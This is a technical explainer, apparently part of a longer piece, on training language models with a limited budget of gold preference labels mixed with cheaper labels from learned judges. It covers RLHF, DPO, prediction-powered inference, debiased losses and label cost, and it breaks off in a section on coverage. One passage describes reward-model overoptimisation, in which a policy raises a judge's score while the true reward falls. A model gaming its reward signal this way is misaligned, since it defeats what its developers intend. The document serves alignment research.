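# Training language models on a limited budget of preference labels: mixing gold labels with labels from a learned judge

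## What gold labels, silver labels and a preference budget are

Developers first pre-train a conversational language model on a large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency. The later stages, called post-training, shape how it responds to users. Much of post-training relies on comparisons. Someone marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes responses like it more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method of this kind.

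Trustworthy comparisons cost money, whether they come from people or from a strong language model. Developers often buy a limited number, train a smaller model to imitate them, and use it to compare as many more pairs as training needs. The smaller model makes mistakes, and tends to make more as the responses of the model being trained change. A developer on a limited budget therefore has to know how many bought comparisons the smaller model's comparisons can replace, and when during training to buy.

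### From a preference pair to a trained policy

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as better. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators often choose a point on a scale, which may have five points with a tie in the middle or eight points with no tie. Developers commonly reduce this answer to one bit before training. The label only compares the two responses, so the preferred one may still be wrong.

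To learn from such labels, developers need a model of how they arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. It assigns each response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of preferring one response depend on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

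A response is preferred 50 per cent of the time when the two rewards are equal, 73 per cent when its reward is one unit higher and 95 per cent when it is three units higher. So even a careful annotator's labels are nearly random when the rewards are close. Because the probabilities depend only on the gap between the rewards, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them, and the absolute level of a reward has no meaning.

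A reward model is a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number, the estimated reward $r_\phi(x,y)$. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which is small when the model scores preferred responses well above rejected ones. After fitting, the reward model can score any response, including those that no annotator has seen. Given two new responses, it can also label the pair, simply by which score is higher.

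The language model under training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$. Two ways of training it recur throughout this literature. The older is reinforcement learning against the reward model. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts probability towards high-scoring responses. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

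The second term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy before this stage. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately and discourages collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The other way is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the same objective. For any reward $r$, the best policy under the KL penalty has a known form: it is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

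$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising sum over all possible responses, far too large to compute. But $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only their difference, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss yields a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

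Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

In its original form, DPO trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs and needs neither a reward model nor new samples from the policy. Later variants sample new pairs from the policy as it changes, and these pairs need labels. A reward model can score the new samples, as it does in PPO, but DPO uses only which response in each pair scores higher.

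### Gold and silver labels

A gold label is a preference judgment from the source that the developer wants the policy to satisfy. A silver label comes from a learned judge, usually a reward model, that approximates that source's judgments. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) uses these terms for a method that alternates between collecting gold labels and training the policy on silver ones.

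Gold and silver labels are defined by role, because the same kind of labeller can be the gold source in one study and the silver source in another. In one experiment, Singhal and colleagues used GPT-4 as the gold source and a small reward model as the silver one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human annotators as the gold source and strong language models as the silver one. The annotators could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final judgment themselves. Researchers who want a gold source they can query without limit may use a model instead of people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it.

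Labels from a GPT-4 judge can be gold or silver, depending on the goal. If the goal is a policy whose responses GPT-4 rates highly, the labels are gold by definition, and the experiment has no standard by which they could be wrong. If the goal is to satisfy people, the same labels are silver, and every disagreement with people is an error. An experiment of the first kind measures savings in GPT-4 labels, which carry over to human labels only to the extent that the two sources behave alike. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic preference data is consistent but biased. This difference matters for a budget because buying more labels averages out noise but does not reduce bias.

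If a developer trains a reward model on GPT-4's labels, the reward model's labels are silver relative to GPT-4. They are two steps removed from human judgment, because they combine GPT-4's differences from people with the reward model's own differences from GPT-4. But an experimenter can treat a reward model's labels as gold by defining its score as the target, as Singhal and colleagues did in another experiment with EurusRM, a ready-made reward model.

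The policy can also serve as its own judge. Under DPO, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is an implicit reward, so the policy can rank two of its own responses without a separate judge model. These labels are silver because they don't come from the gold source. A separate judge can learn from gold labels alone, but a policy that labels its own training data also learns from its silver labels, so its mistakes can feed back into its later judgments.

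*Skywork-Reward-V2* fits the definition a little loosely. Its silver labellers are general language models that see similar human-labelled pairs as examples in their prompt, so the gold labels influence their judgments without retraining. It also differs from D2PO in using the silver labels to train a reward model rather than the policy.

### Why a learned judge goes wrong

Distribution shift is the drift of the policy's responses away from those the judge was trained on. A reward model is typically trained on responses that the policy wrote before its own training began. Training then changes how the policy writes, for instance by making its responses longer, so the judge has to compare responses unlike those in its training data. Singhal and colleagues tracked a reward model that was trained on 50,000 gold labels and kept fixed while the policy trained. On tasks with a known reward, its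 agreement with the gold source on fresh pairs generally declined and at some points reached about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. A judge trained only once, before policy training, is called a static judge. A refreshed judge gets new gold labels during policy training, normally on responses sampled from the current policy, which are called on-policy. Lambert notes that practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely than reinforcement-learning theorists do, for responses from the current family of models.

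Overoptimisation is the point at which the judge's score keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues could measure it because their gold source was a model. They optimised against the imitation reward models by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. It followed $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ under reinforcement learning and $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ under best-of-$n$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that depend on the judge (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight above). Part of the cause is selection, because choosing the highest score favours responses that the judge has overrated by chance. Gao and colleagues show, however, that well-behaved random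 error of this sort would only slow the rise of the gold score, so the fall must have some further cause. Overoptimisation also occurs in DPO-type training, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits there too, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

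In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a stronger KL penalty, the obvious defence against a poor judge, acted like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. If it holds, the penalty limits the damage but does not improve the judge, which takes more gold labels or better chosen ones.

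### The budget and what it leaves open

The preference budget $P$ is the total number of gold labels that a developer may buy over the whole of training. In the notation of Singhal and colleagues,

$$P=\sum_{t=0}^{T_P}|D_t|,$$

where $D_0$ is the batch bought before policy training begins, and $D_1$ to $D_{T_P}$ are the batches bought in $T_P$ later gold rounds. With $T_P=0$ the judge is static. The silver-to-gold ratio is the number of silver labels used to train the policy for each gold label bought.

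Published ratios are comparable only if the initial labels are counted the same way in each. In their main run with GPT-4 as the gold source, Singhal and colleagues bought 100 labels in each of five rounds and trained the policy on 1,280 examples between rounds, a ratio of about 13 to 1. But they had already started the judge and the policy on some 1,600 labelled pairs. Including those pairs in the budget, as the formula requires, lowers the ratio to about 3 to 1.

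A budget leaves three choices open: how many gold labels to buy, when to buy them, and which pairs to buy them for. (How to divide money between gold and silver labels has a statistical theory of its own.)

On the number, there seems to be a floor. Gao and colleagues found that below roughly 2,000 comparisons reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same labels four times gave no gain in the gold score, whereas four times as many labels gave a substantial one. Above the floor, returns diminish fast. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that no policy can gain more than

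$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

over its starting point, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ the spread of gold rewards (no longer the logistic function) and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $K$ is not the binding limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by about 40 per cent when $p$ is close to 1, and by about 80 per cent when only one response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt: a small return on a thousandfold increase in either case. The same square-root-of-a-logarithm form fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their proof assumes, though, that the developer fixes all the pairs before learning anything about the rewards. It therefore puts no ceiling on what a developer can gain by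 choosing later pairs in the light of earlier labels.

Logistics partly determine when to buy labels. A language model can provide them at any time. According to Lambert, vendors deliver human labels in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of about \$500,000, and buyers have to book work in sought-after fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Supplying human labels continuously as a training run progresses is harder for a vendor than delivering one large batch.

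The choice of which pairs to label can matter as much as how many are labelled. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated 100 items with hidden values and compared rules for pairing them. A rule that favoured pairs with an uncertain outcome needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs with a Bradley–Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to do better. The size of the saving may not carry over to language models, because the simulation did not include one and its items had fixed values, unlike a policy's responses. The choice of rule also affects when labels can be collected. Random pairs can all go to annotators at once, but the better rule needs the results of one round before it can select pairs for the next. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) applies the idea to real responses, selecting pairs that a large language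 model then labels in place of human annotators.

### What a label costs

The 500 GPT-4 labels in the run just described cost \$60, or 12 cents each, at 2024 prices. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, a human preference costs around \$1 or more, and sometimes above \$10 per prompt. He puts a judgment from a language model, such as 2024's GPT-4o, at less than one cent.

Human labels cost more when they require experts. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 1,530 pairwise preferences and 1,539 rubric scores from 51 lawyers and estimated the work's value at \$48,500, an average of about \$16 per judgment. The estimate uses assumed hourly rates of \$125 and \$1,000, and some of the lawyers worked for free. Labels for simple tasks cost less. For marking hate speech in TikTok comments, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports 8.3 cents per human label and 0.1 cents per label from GPT-5.2.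 Classifying a short comment is quicker than comparing two long responses.

A label from a language model can cost more than one from a crowdworker. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates 36 cents per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, at about 10,000 tokens each, while crowdworkers cost 41 pence for an example annotated by three people, or about 14 pence per person. For a model on the developer's own hardware, the estimate is at most a quarter of a cent per example. Silver labels from a small reward model are similarly cheap. They carry no annotation fee, but the policy still has to generate both responses and train on them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Singhal and colleagues needed around 18 hours of computing for 200 training steps.

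## Statistical theory: how many gold labels a silver label can replace

In the simplest case, a developer trains nothing and only wants to know how often the gold source would prefer model A's response to model B's across a large, fixed set of response pairs. The average of gold labels on $n$ randomly chosen pairs is an unbiased estimate of that share, with variance $s^2/n$, where $s^2$ is the variance of a single label and is at most 1/4. Silver labels are cheap enough to cover every pair, which removes nearly all of the random error, but the judge may favour A more or less often than the gold source does.

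Suppose the gold source prefers A on 55 per cent of pairs and the judge on 60 per cent. Silver labels alone, however many there are, give an estimate that is five points too high. A sample of 100 gold labels has a typical error of about the same size, so an unlimited supply of uncorrected silver labels can replace only about 100 gold labels. A developer who has 30 gold labels would therefore do better to trust the judge than to rely on them, but would do worse with 1,000. Measuring the judge's bias, however, requires gold labels.

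### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses the gold labels for exactly this. The judge gives a silver label $\hat Z_i$ to each of $M$ pairs, and the gold source gives a label $Z_i$ to a random $n$ of them. The pairs that carry both labels show how far the judge is off on average, and the estimator takes that amount away from the silver average:

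$$\hat\theta=\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat Z_i+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Z_i-\lambda\hat Z_i\big).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. It affects the estimate's variance but not its expectation, because the two silver averages have the same expectation and cancel on average. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the judge is badly biased.

The variance is smallest when $\lambda=\mathrm{Cov}(Z,\hat Z)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat Z)$, the slope of a regression of gold labels on silver ones. With that choice each gold label splits into a part that the silver label predicts, $\lambda\hat Z$, and a remainder uncorrelated with it. If $r$ is the correlation between the two labels, the predictable part has variance $r^2s^2$ and the remainder $(1-r^2)s^2$. The estimator averages the remainder over $n$ pairs and the predictable part over all $M$, and since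 the two are uncorrelated their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=s^2\left[\frac{1-r^2}{n}+\frac{r^2}{M}\right].$$

Adding silver labels shrinks only the second term. As $M$ grows, that term approaches zero, leaving the variance of an estimate from $n/(1-r^2)$ gold labels alone. With $r=0.7$, 1,000 gold labels plus any number of silver labels are worth at most about 1,960 gold labels.

Developers usually report how often a judge agrees with the gold source, not the correlation. If both sources pick each side half the time, an agreement rate $a$ corresponds to $r=2a-1$. Agreement of 85 per cent gives $r=0.7$, and 75 per cent gives $r=0.5$, which raises the effective number of gold labels by only a third.

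Noise in the gold labels also limits $r$, because $r$ measures how well the judge predicts individual labels, including their unpredictable noise. If annotators chose the better response 75 per cent of the time on every pair, two of them would agree on 62.5 per cent of pairs. A judge that always picked the better response would agree with each annotator on 75 per cent, so even this judge would have $r=0.5$.

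Setting $\lambda=1$ and subtracting the whole measured bias can give a worse estimate than using gold labels alone. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this happens when the variance of the silver labels exceeds twice their covariance with the gold labels. For evenly split labels, this means that silver and gold agree less than 75 per cent of the time. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this problem by estimating the best $\lambda$ from the data, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the gold labels.

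*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied the method to product search, estimating what share of a search engine's top four results were relevant. With 30 gold-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45. Adding judgments from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000 more queries reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 gold labels alone would give. The judgments cost \$946, or about \$50 for each gold label they replaced, which is not cheap. But Divekar found that 3,000 silver-labelled queries did almost as well as 60,000, and at the same rate those would cost about \$47. This agrees with the formula, in which the silver term is already negligible once $M$ is a hundred times $n$.

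### Dividing a budget

Let a gold label cost $c_g$ and a silver label $c_s$. The best division of a fixed budget is the one at which another dollar reduces the variance equally in either use. Differentiating the variance formula gives

$$\frac{1-r^2}{c_g\,n^2}=\frac{r^2}{c_s\,M^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac nM=\sqrt{\frac{(1-r^2)\,c_s}{r^2\,c_g}}.$$

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived this rule with the judge's mean squared error in place of $(1-r^2)s^2$.

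Suppose $r=0.7$, a gold label costs 100 times as much as a silver one, and the budget would cover 1,000 gold labels. Lambert's figures imply about this price ratio between a person and a language model. The rule gives $n/M=\sqrt{0.51\times0.01/0.49}\approx0.102$, so the developer should buy about 910 gold labels and spend the rest on about 8,900 silver ones, including one for each gold-labelled pair. The variance is then $s^2(0.51/910+0.49/8{,}900)$, the same as for about 1,630 gold labels alone. The table repeats the calculation for other judges, assuming evenly split labels.

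| Agreement with gold | $r$ | Gold labels bought | Silver labels bought | Worth in gold labels | Worth if silver labels were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 970 | 3,000 | 1,030 | 1,100 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 945 | 5,500 | 1,190 | 1,330 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 910 | 8,900 | 1,630 | 1,960 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 830 | 17,100 | 3,620 | 5,260 |

Even with the best of these judges, 83 per cent of the money goes on gold labels. A better judge makes each gold label count for more, but it hardly changes how many the developer should buy. A sufficiently poor judge is not worth even its small fee. If a gold label costs 100 times as much as a silver one, the break-even point is $r\approx0.2$, or 60 per cent agreement.

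These figures assume that the developer picks pairs for gold labelling at random. If the judge errs more on some pairs than on others, the developer does better by buying gold labels where errors are more likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the best probability of buying a gold label for a pair is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that pair, up to a threshold above which every pair gets one. Suppose a judge is always right on three quarters of the pairs and guesses on the rest. If the developer picks pairs for gold labelling at random, the same budget is worth about 1,650 gold labels. It is worth about 5,560 if the developer knows which quarter the judge guesses on and buys gold labels only there.

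No real developer has such exact knowledge. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the rule needs error estimates before there are labels to estimate them from, and that judges' reported uncertainty is imperfect. Noisy gold labels also leave some unpredictable error on every pair, which narrows the contrast between easy and hard pairs. Later experiments with human labels test how well such routing works in practice.

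### Why a weak judge can at most halve the bill

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that $r^2$ is at most one half when the model under evaluation is at least as good as the judge. Then $1/(1-r^2)$ is at most 2, so adding silver labels helps at most as much as doubling the number of gold labels.

The theorem applies to scores of 0 or 1, such as a right or wrong answer, or a win or loss against another model. The model's true average score is $b$, and the judge's score matches the true one with probability $a$. The theorem requires $0.5\le a\le b$, so the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model fails. It also assumes that the gold labels come from a random sample and that the estimator is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box, without modelling how the judge's errors depend on the prompt.

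To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and the judge scores 90 per cent of the answers correctly. In the best case, the judge catches every failure and its only mistakes are failing correct answers. It then fails twice as many answers as it should, and half of those are correct. The correlation between its labels and the gold labels is 0.67, which makes the gold labels worth 1.8 times their number. In the worst case, the judge passes everything. It still agrees with the gold source 90 per cent of the time, but its labels are constant and therefore worth nothing. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that no agreement rate below 100 per cent guarantees any saving.

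Dorner and colleagues also measured the best possible saving on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of chatbot responses and GPT-4 served as judge, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. The theorem is hardly needed to explain the MT-Bench result, because the 85 per cent agreement they quote between judges and experts alone implies a factor of 1.96 when labels are evenly split. The condition $a\le b$ is also an awkward measure of relative ability in pairwise comparisons, because $b$ is a win rate and depends on the opponents.

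The saving can exceed a factor of two if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that makes $\epsilon$ times as many mistakes can reach a factor of $2/\epsilon$, so one that makes half as many can reach four. A judge may make fewer mistakes because judging is easier than the task, or because there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Letting the judge report probabilities instead of yes or no increased the saving in every MMLU comparison, though the saving stayed below two for the strongest models.

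The theorem applies to evaluation and does not limit what a policy can gain from training on silver labels. Evaluation requires an unbiased estimate, while training requires only labels that favour the better response on average. Consider a judge that copies the gold label but flips it at random 40 per cent of the time. Its correlation with the gold source is 0.2, so in evaluation its labels increase the effective size of a gold sample by at most 4 per cent. But if the gold source prefers a response with probability $g$, this judge prefers it with probability $0.4+0.2g$, which is above one half whenever $g$ is. With enough of these silver labels and no gold ones, a policy could still learn which response is better in every pair. If the judge instead consistently favours, say, longer responses, more silver labels only reinforce that preference in the policy. The value of silver labels in training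 therefore depends far more on the kind of errors the judge makes than on their number.

### Correcting a training loss

A training loss is an average over pairs, so the same subtraction works on it. The developer computes the loss on silver labels, measures on the gold-labelled pairs how much the silver loss differs from the gold loss, and removes the difference. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, did this for DPO. Write $\ell(Z)$ for the DPO loss on one pair given label $Z$, which is 1 if the labeller prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. With $N$ silver-labelled pairs and $n$ pairs that carry both labels, the debiased loss is

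$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{silver}}\ell(\hat Z_i)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{gold}}w_i\big[\ell(\hat Z_i)-\ell(Z_i)\big].$$

Under the DPO loss, the bracket equals $(Z_i-\hat Z_i)\,u_i$, where $u_i$ is the policy's implicit reward for the first response minus that for the second. It is zero when the judge and the person agree. When they disagree, it pushes the policy towards the person's choice, and the push does not weaken as the policy comes to favour that choice.

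The gold and silver pairs may come from different models, so the density ratio $w_i$ reweights the gold pairs to resemble a sample from the model that wrote the silver pairs. Each response's probability under the silver pairs' model is divided by its probability under the gold pairs' model, and $w_i$ is the product of these ratios for the two responses in a pair. For long texts, small differences between the models can make the ratios extreme. If the silver pairs' model gives each token 2 per cent more probability than the gold pairs' model does, the ratio for a 200-token response is about 52.

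Xia and colleagues bound the reward that their policy loses relative to the best possible one by a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac vN}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert\hat w-w\rVert\right).$$

Here $v$ measures the flexibility of the policy class, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and the last term is the error in the estimated density ratio. Taken literally, the bound makes $n$ gold labels worth $n/\nu$. But this requires a strict assumption about the judge, that disagreement is rare for every prompt and pair of responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people are split on close pairs, so no judge can satisfy this assumption on those pairs. The constants also matter. When estimating an average preference with evenly split labels and no net bias, subtracting the full bias makes $n$ gold labels worth $n/(4\nu)$, which is less than $n$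 when the judge disagrees with people on more than a quarter of pairs. The bound also depends on $\epsilon$, a lower limit on the probability that the reference model gives to any response, which is astronomically small for a text of ordinary length. The bound is therefore useful for showing how the error scales with the number of labels, but not for estimating its size.

In their experiments, Xia and colleagues took fully labelled preference data, flipped 40 per cent of the labels at random to imitate an AI judge, and restored the true labels on 20 per cent of the pairs. In one task, a 125-million-parameter policy continued film reviews in a positive tone, with GPT-4o mini standing in for the person. The policy trained on the mixed labels without correction beat its starting point on 83.9 per cent of prompts. Debiased DPO raised this to 93.3 per cent, while training on all the true labels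 gave 96.1 per cent, so the correction closed about three quarters of the gap.

The result is encouraging but doesn't establish that the silver labels helped, because neither of the two comparison policies trained on the gold fifth alone. At the start of DPO training, flipping 40 per cent of labels at random gives the gold and silver gradients a correlation of roughly 0.2, so by the formula for averages the corrected silver labels should add almost nothing to the gold ones. Most of the improvement may have come from giving the gold labels more weight. The experiment also used random flips, which weaken the judge's preferences without reversing any. The method is meant to fix errors that reverse some of them, such as a bias towards length or the judge's own style.

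The second method of Xia and colleagues, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), does not use the Bradley–Terry model. It directly estimates the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the reference model's, starting with the judge's estimate and correcting it with reweighted differences between human and silver labels. The correction is doubly robust, meaning that the estimate converges to the truth if either the judge's probabilities or the model behind the gold pairs is right. The errors in the two enter the final bound only as a product.

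With many more silver than gold labels, DIPO also reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can have without assuming a particular form for people's preferences. This result requires the judge's error to shrink to zero as data accumulate. A judge that keeps learning from gold labels might come close to meeting this condition, but a fixed language model with a fixed bias would not. Even if the judge's error does shrink to zero, the bound on the policy's loss still contains a term of order $\sqrt{v/n}$ that no number of silver labels can remove, just as none can remove $(1-r^2)/n$ from the variance of an average.

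*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar correction into DPO for image generators, with silver labels from either a vision-language model or the image generator itself. Its loss is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes, provided the gold-labelled pairs are a random sample of all pairs, as they are in the paper's experiments. The reported results match those from fully human-labelled data and are sometimes slightly better, so full human labelling is evidently not the theoretical upper bound that the paper describes. One possible explanation is that a human label is a single noisy answer, while a good judge can come closer to what most people would say.

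Pham and colleagues also show that the loss is equivalent to ordinary training with altered target labels for the gold-labelled pairs. Each altered target is the silver label plus the difference between the gold and silver labels, multiplied by the ratio of all pairs to gold pairs. If one pair in five is gold-labelled and the judge wrongly says 1 where the person says 0, the target becomes −4. A policy flexible enough to fit single pairs could then lower the loss without limit by making its preference on those few pairs ever more extreme. Debiased DPO has the same weakness. The theorems exclude this by limiting the policy class, but a large language model can memorise individual pairs, so in practice preventing it requires stopping training early or capping the correction.

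Their convergence theorem also requires the judge to be trained on data independent of the policy's training data. This matters for any learned judge, because a reward model is more accurate on the gold pairs it was trained on than on new ones. Measuring its bias on those pairs gives too low an estimate, which makes the correction too small. The developer has to hold some gold labels back from the judge's training, or train two judges on two halves of the data and correct each on the half it has not seen. The budget calculation above took the judge as given, so it does not account for the held-back labels or the second judge.

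### Choosing which labels to buy

The debiased losses treat the gold labels as given. Other work studies which labels to buy with the budget, and it makes more specific assumptions about errors.

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers when to buy true answers and when to buy cheaper preferences. Two AI models each guess the answer for every item, free of charge. A person can then say which guess is closer to the truth, at a cost of 1, or supply the true answer, at a cost of $\rho>1$. The paper's method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, starts from a small labelled set, estimates how much each purchase would reduce the variance of the final estimate, and decides whether to buy a true answer, a preference or nothing for each item. The AI guesses may be biased in any way, but the choice of what to buy may depend only on the item and the two guesses, and the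 person's preference must follow from the true answer without error.

Under these conditions the developer needs some true answers, because without them the estimate does not converge to the right value however many preferences the developer buys. Preferences are worth adding only if they provide enough information for their price. The method estimates a quantity about a population, which in the paper's example was the link between hedging words and politeness in online requests. The experiment did not include training a policy, and its preferences were computed from existing human scores, whereas real annotators make mistakes when they compare two long responses.

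*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a bias that can arise when a developer selects pairs instead of sampling them at random. Suppose a judge overrates long responses, and length is unrelated to accuracy in a random sample. The judge's errors then cancel out when the developer uses its labels to estimate how much people value accuracy. But if the developer selects pairs in which the more accurate response also tends to be longer, the errors tend to favor the more accurate response, and the developer overestimates how much people value accuracy. The same judge can therefore be well calibrated on the random sample and biased on the selected one.

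The developer can model the judge's bias and estimate it together with the reward. The model assumes that the judge's log-odds of preferring a response equal the human log-odds plus a weighted sum of known features, such as a difference in length, with unknown weights. This is the strongest of the assumptions about the judge, because any error that the features don't describe goes uncorrected. In return, the developer can calculate how much each silver label reveals about human preferences after accounting for the bias. With one reward feature and one bias feature, the silver labels retain a fraction $1-c^2$ of their information, where $c$ is the correlation between the two features over the selected pairs. At $c=0.8$ that is 36 per cent. The design therefore favours pairs that make the two features less correlated.

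Du and colleagues tested it on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, with 17 judges and 15 budgets. The loss from acting on the fitted reward was on average 29.1 per cent lower than with a design that ignored the overlap between reward and bias. They measured that loss on a proxy policy defined by the fitted reward, not on a trained language model. They also show that errors in the learned bias features can reverse the advantage.

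Removing a judge's apparent bias can make its labels less accurate if the gold source shares the preference being removed. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), removing a judge's preference for length helped where length was unrelated to quality. On Nectar, a dataset whose gold labels are GPT-4's rankings of answers, doing so lowered the share of the true top two answers recovered from 0.58 to 0.52. GPT-4's rankings favor detailed answers, so the preference for length was partly correct. Finding out whether the gold source shares a judge's preference requires gold labels.

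### A policy that moves

All these results apply to one fixed population of pairs, but they still allow some kinds of adaptive collection. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) let earlier human votes influence which two models people compare next, and correct for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that the platform would choose that pair. They prove that some random sampling must continue indefinitely if the judge is imperfect. However, their prompts come from a fixed distribution and the competing models do not change.

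The correlation $r$ depends on both the judge and the pairs it labels. Training changes the policy that generates those pairs, so a value of $r$ measured before training can soon be wrong. The static judge of Singhal and colleagues fell to about 50 per cent agreement with the gold source. For evenly split labels, that corresponds to a correlation of about zero, so by the variance formula a silver label replaced almost no gold labels. Training also favours responses that the judge overrates, so a judge whose errors cancelled on the first batch of pairs can be heavily biased on later ones.

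To address this problem, DIPO samples from the current policy and reweights the old gold pairs to match. However, a weighted sample of $n$ labels has an effective size of only about $n$ divided by the average squared weight. If the gold pairs came from the reference model, that average is at least $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference. At a divergence of 5, 10,000 gold labels therefore have an effective size of at most about 67. Xia and colleagues clip the weights to keep them stable, but clipping reintroduces bias, and their theorems assume that no weights are clipped.

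Collecting new gold labels on the current policy's responses avoids the reweighting, and the fixed-sample formulas then hold approximately within each gold round. But splitting the budget across rounds makes each round's estimate less precise. In the worked example, 910 gold labels in one batch estimate the judge's average bias with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, while five rounds of 182 labels each have a standard error of 2.6 points per round. Pooling the rounds recovers the lost precision only to the extent that the judge makes the same errors in every round.

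## Learning theory: why the timing of gold labels matters

Splitting the budget over several rounds helps only if later labels provide information that earlier ones lack. They often do, because the pairs come from the policy, and a policy early in training rarely generates some of the responses that it later generates routinely. Learning theorists use the term "coverage" for how well the gold-labelled pairs represent the responses that the judge will have to rank.

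### Coverage

Suppose the first policy gives a certain kind of response, C, with probability 0.01. A sampled pair then compares C with another kind of response with probability $2\times0.01\times0.99$, or about 2 times in 100. Once training has raised C's probability to 0.5, about 50 pairs in 100 make this comparison. Pairs that don't make it give no direct information about whether C is good.

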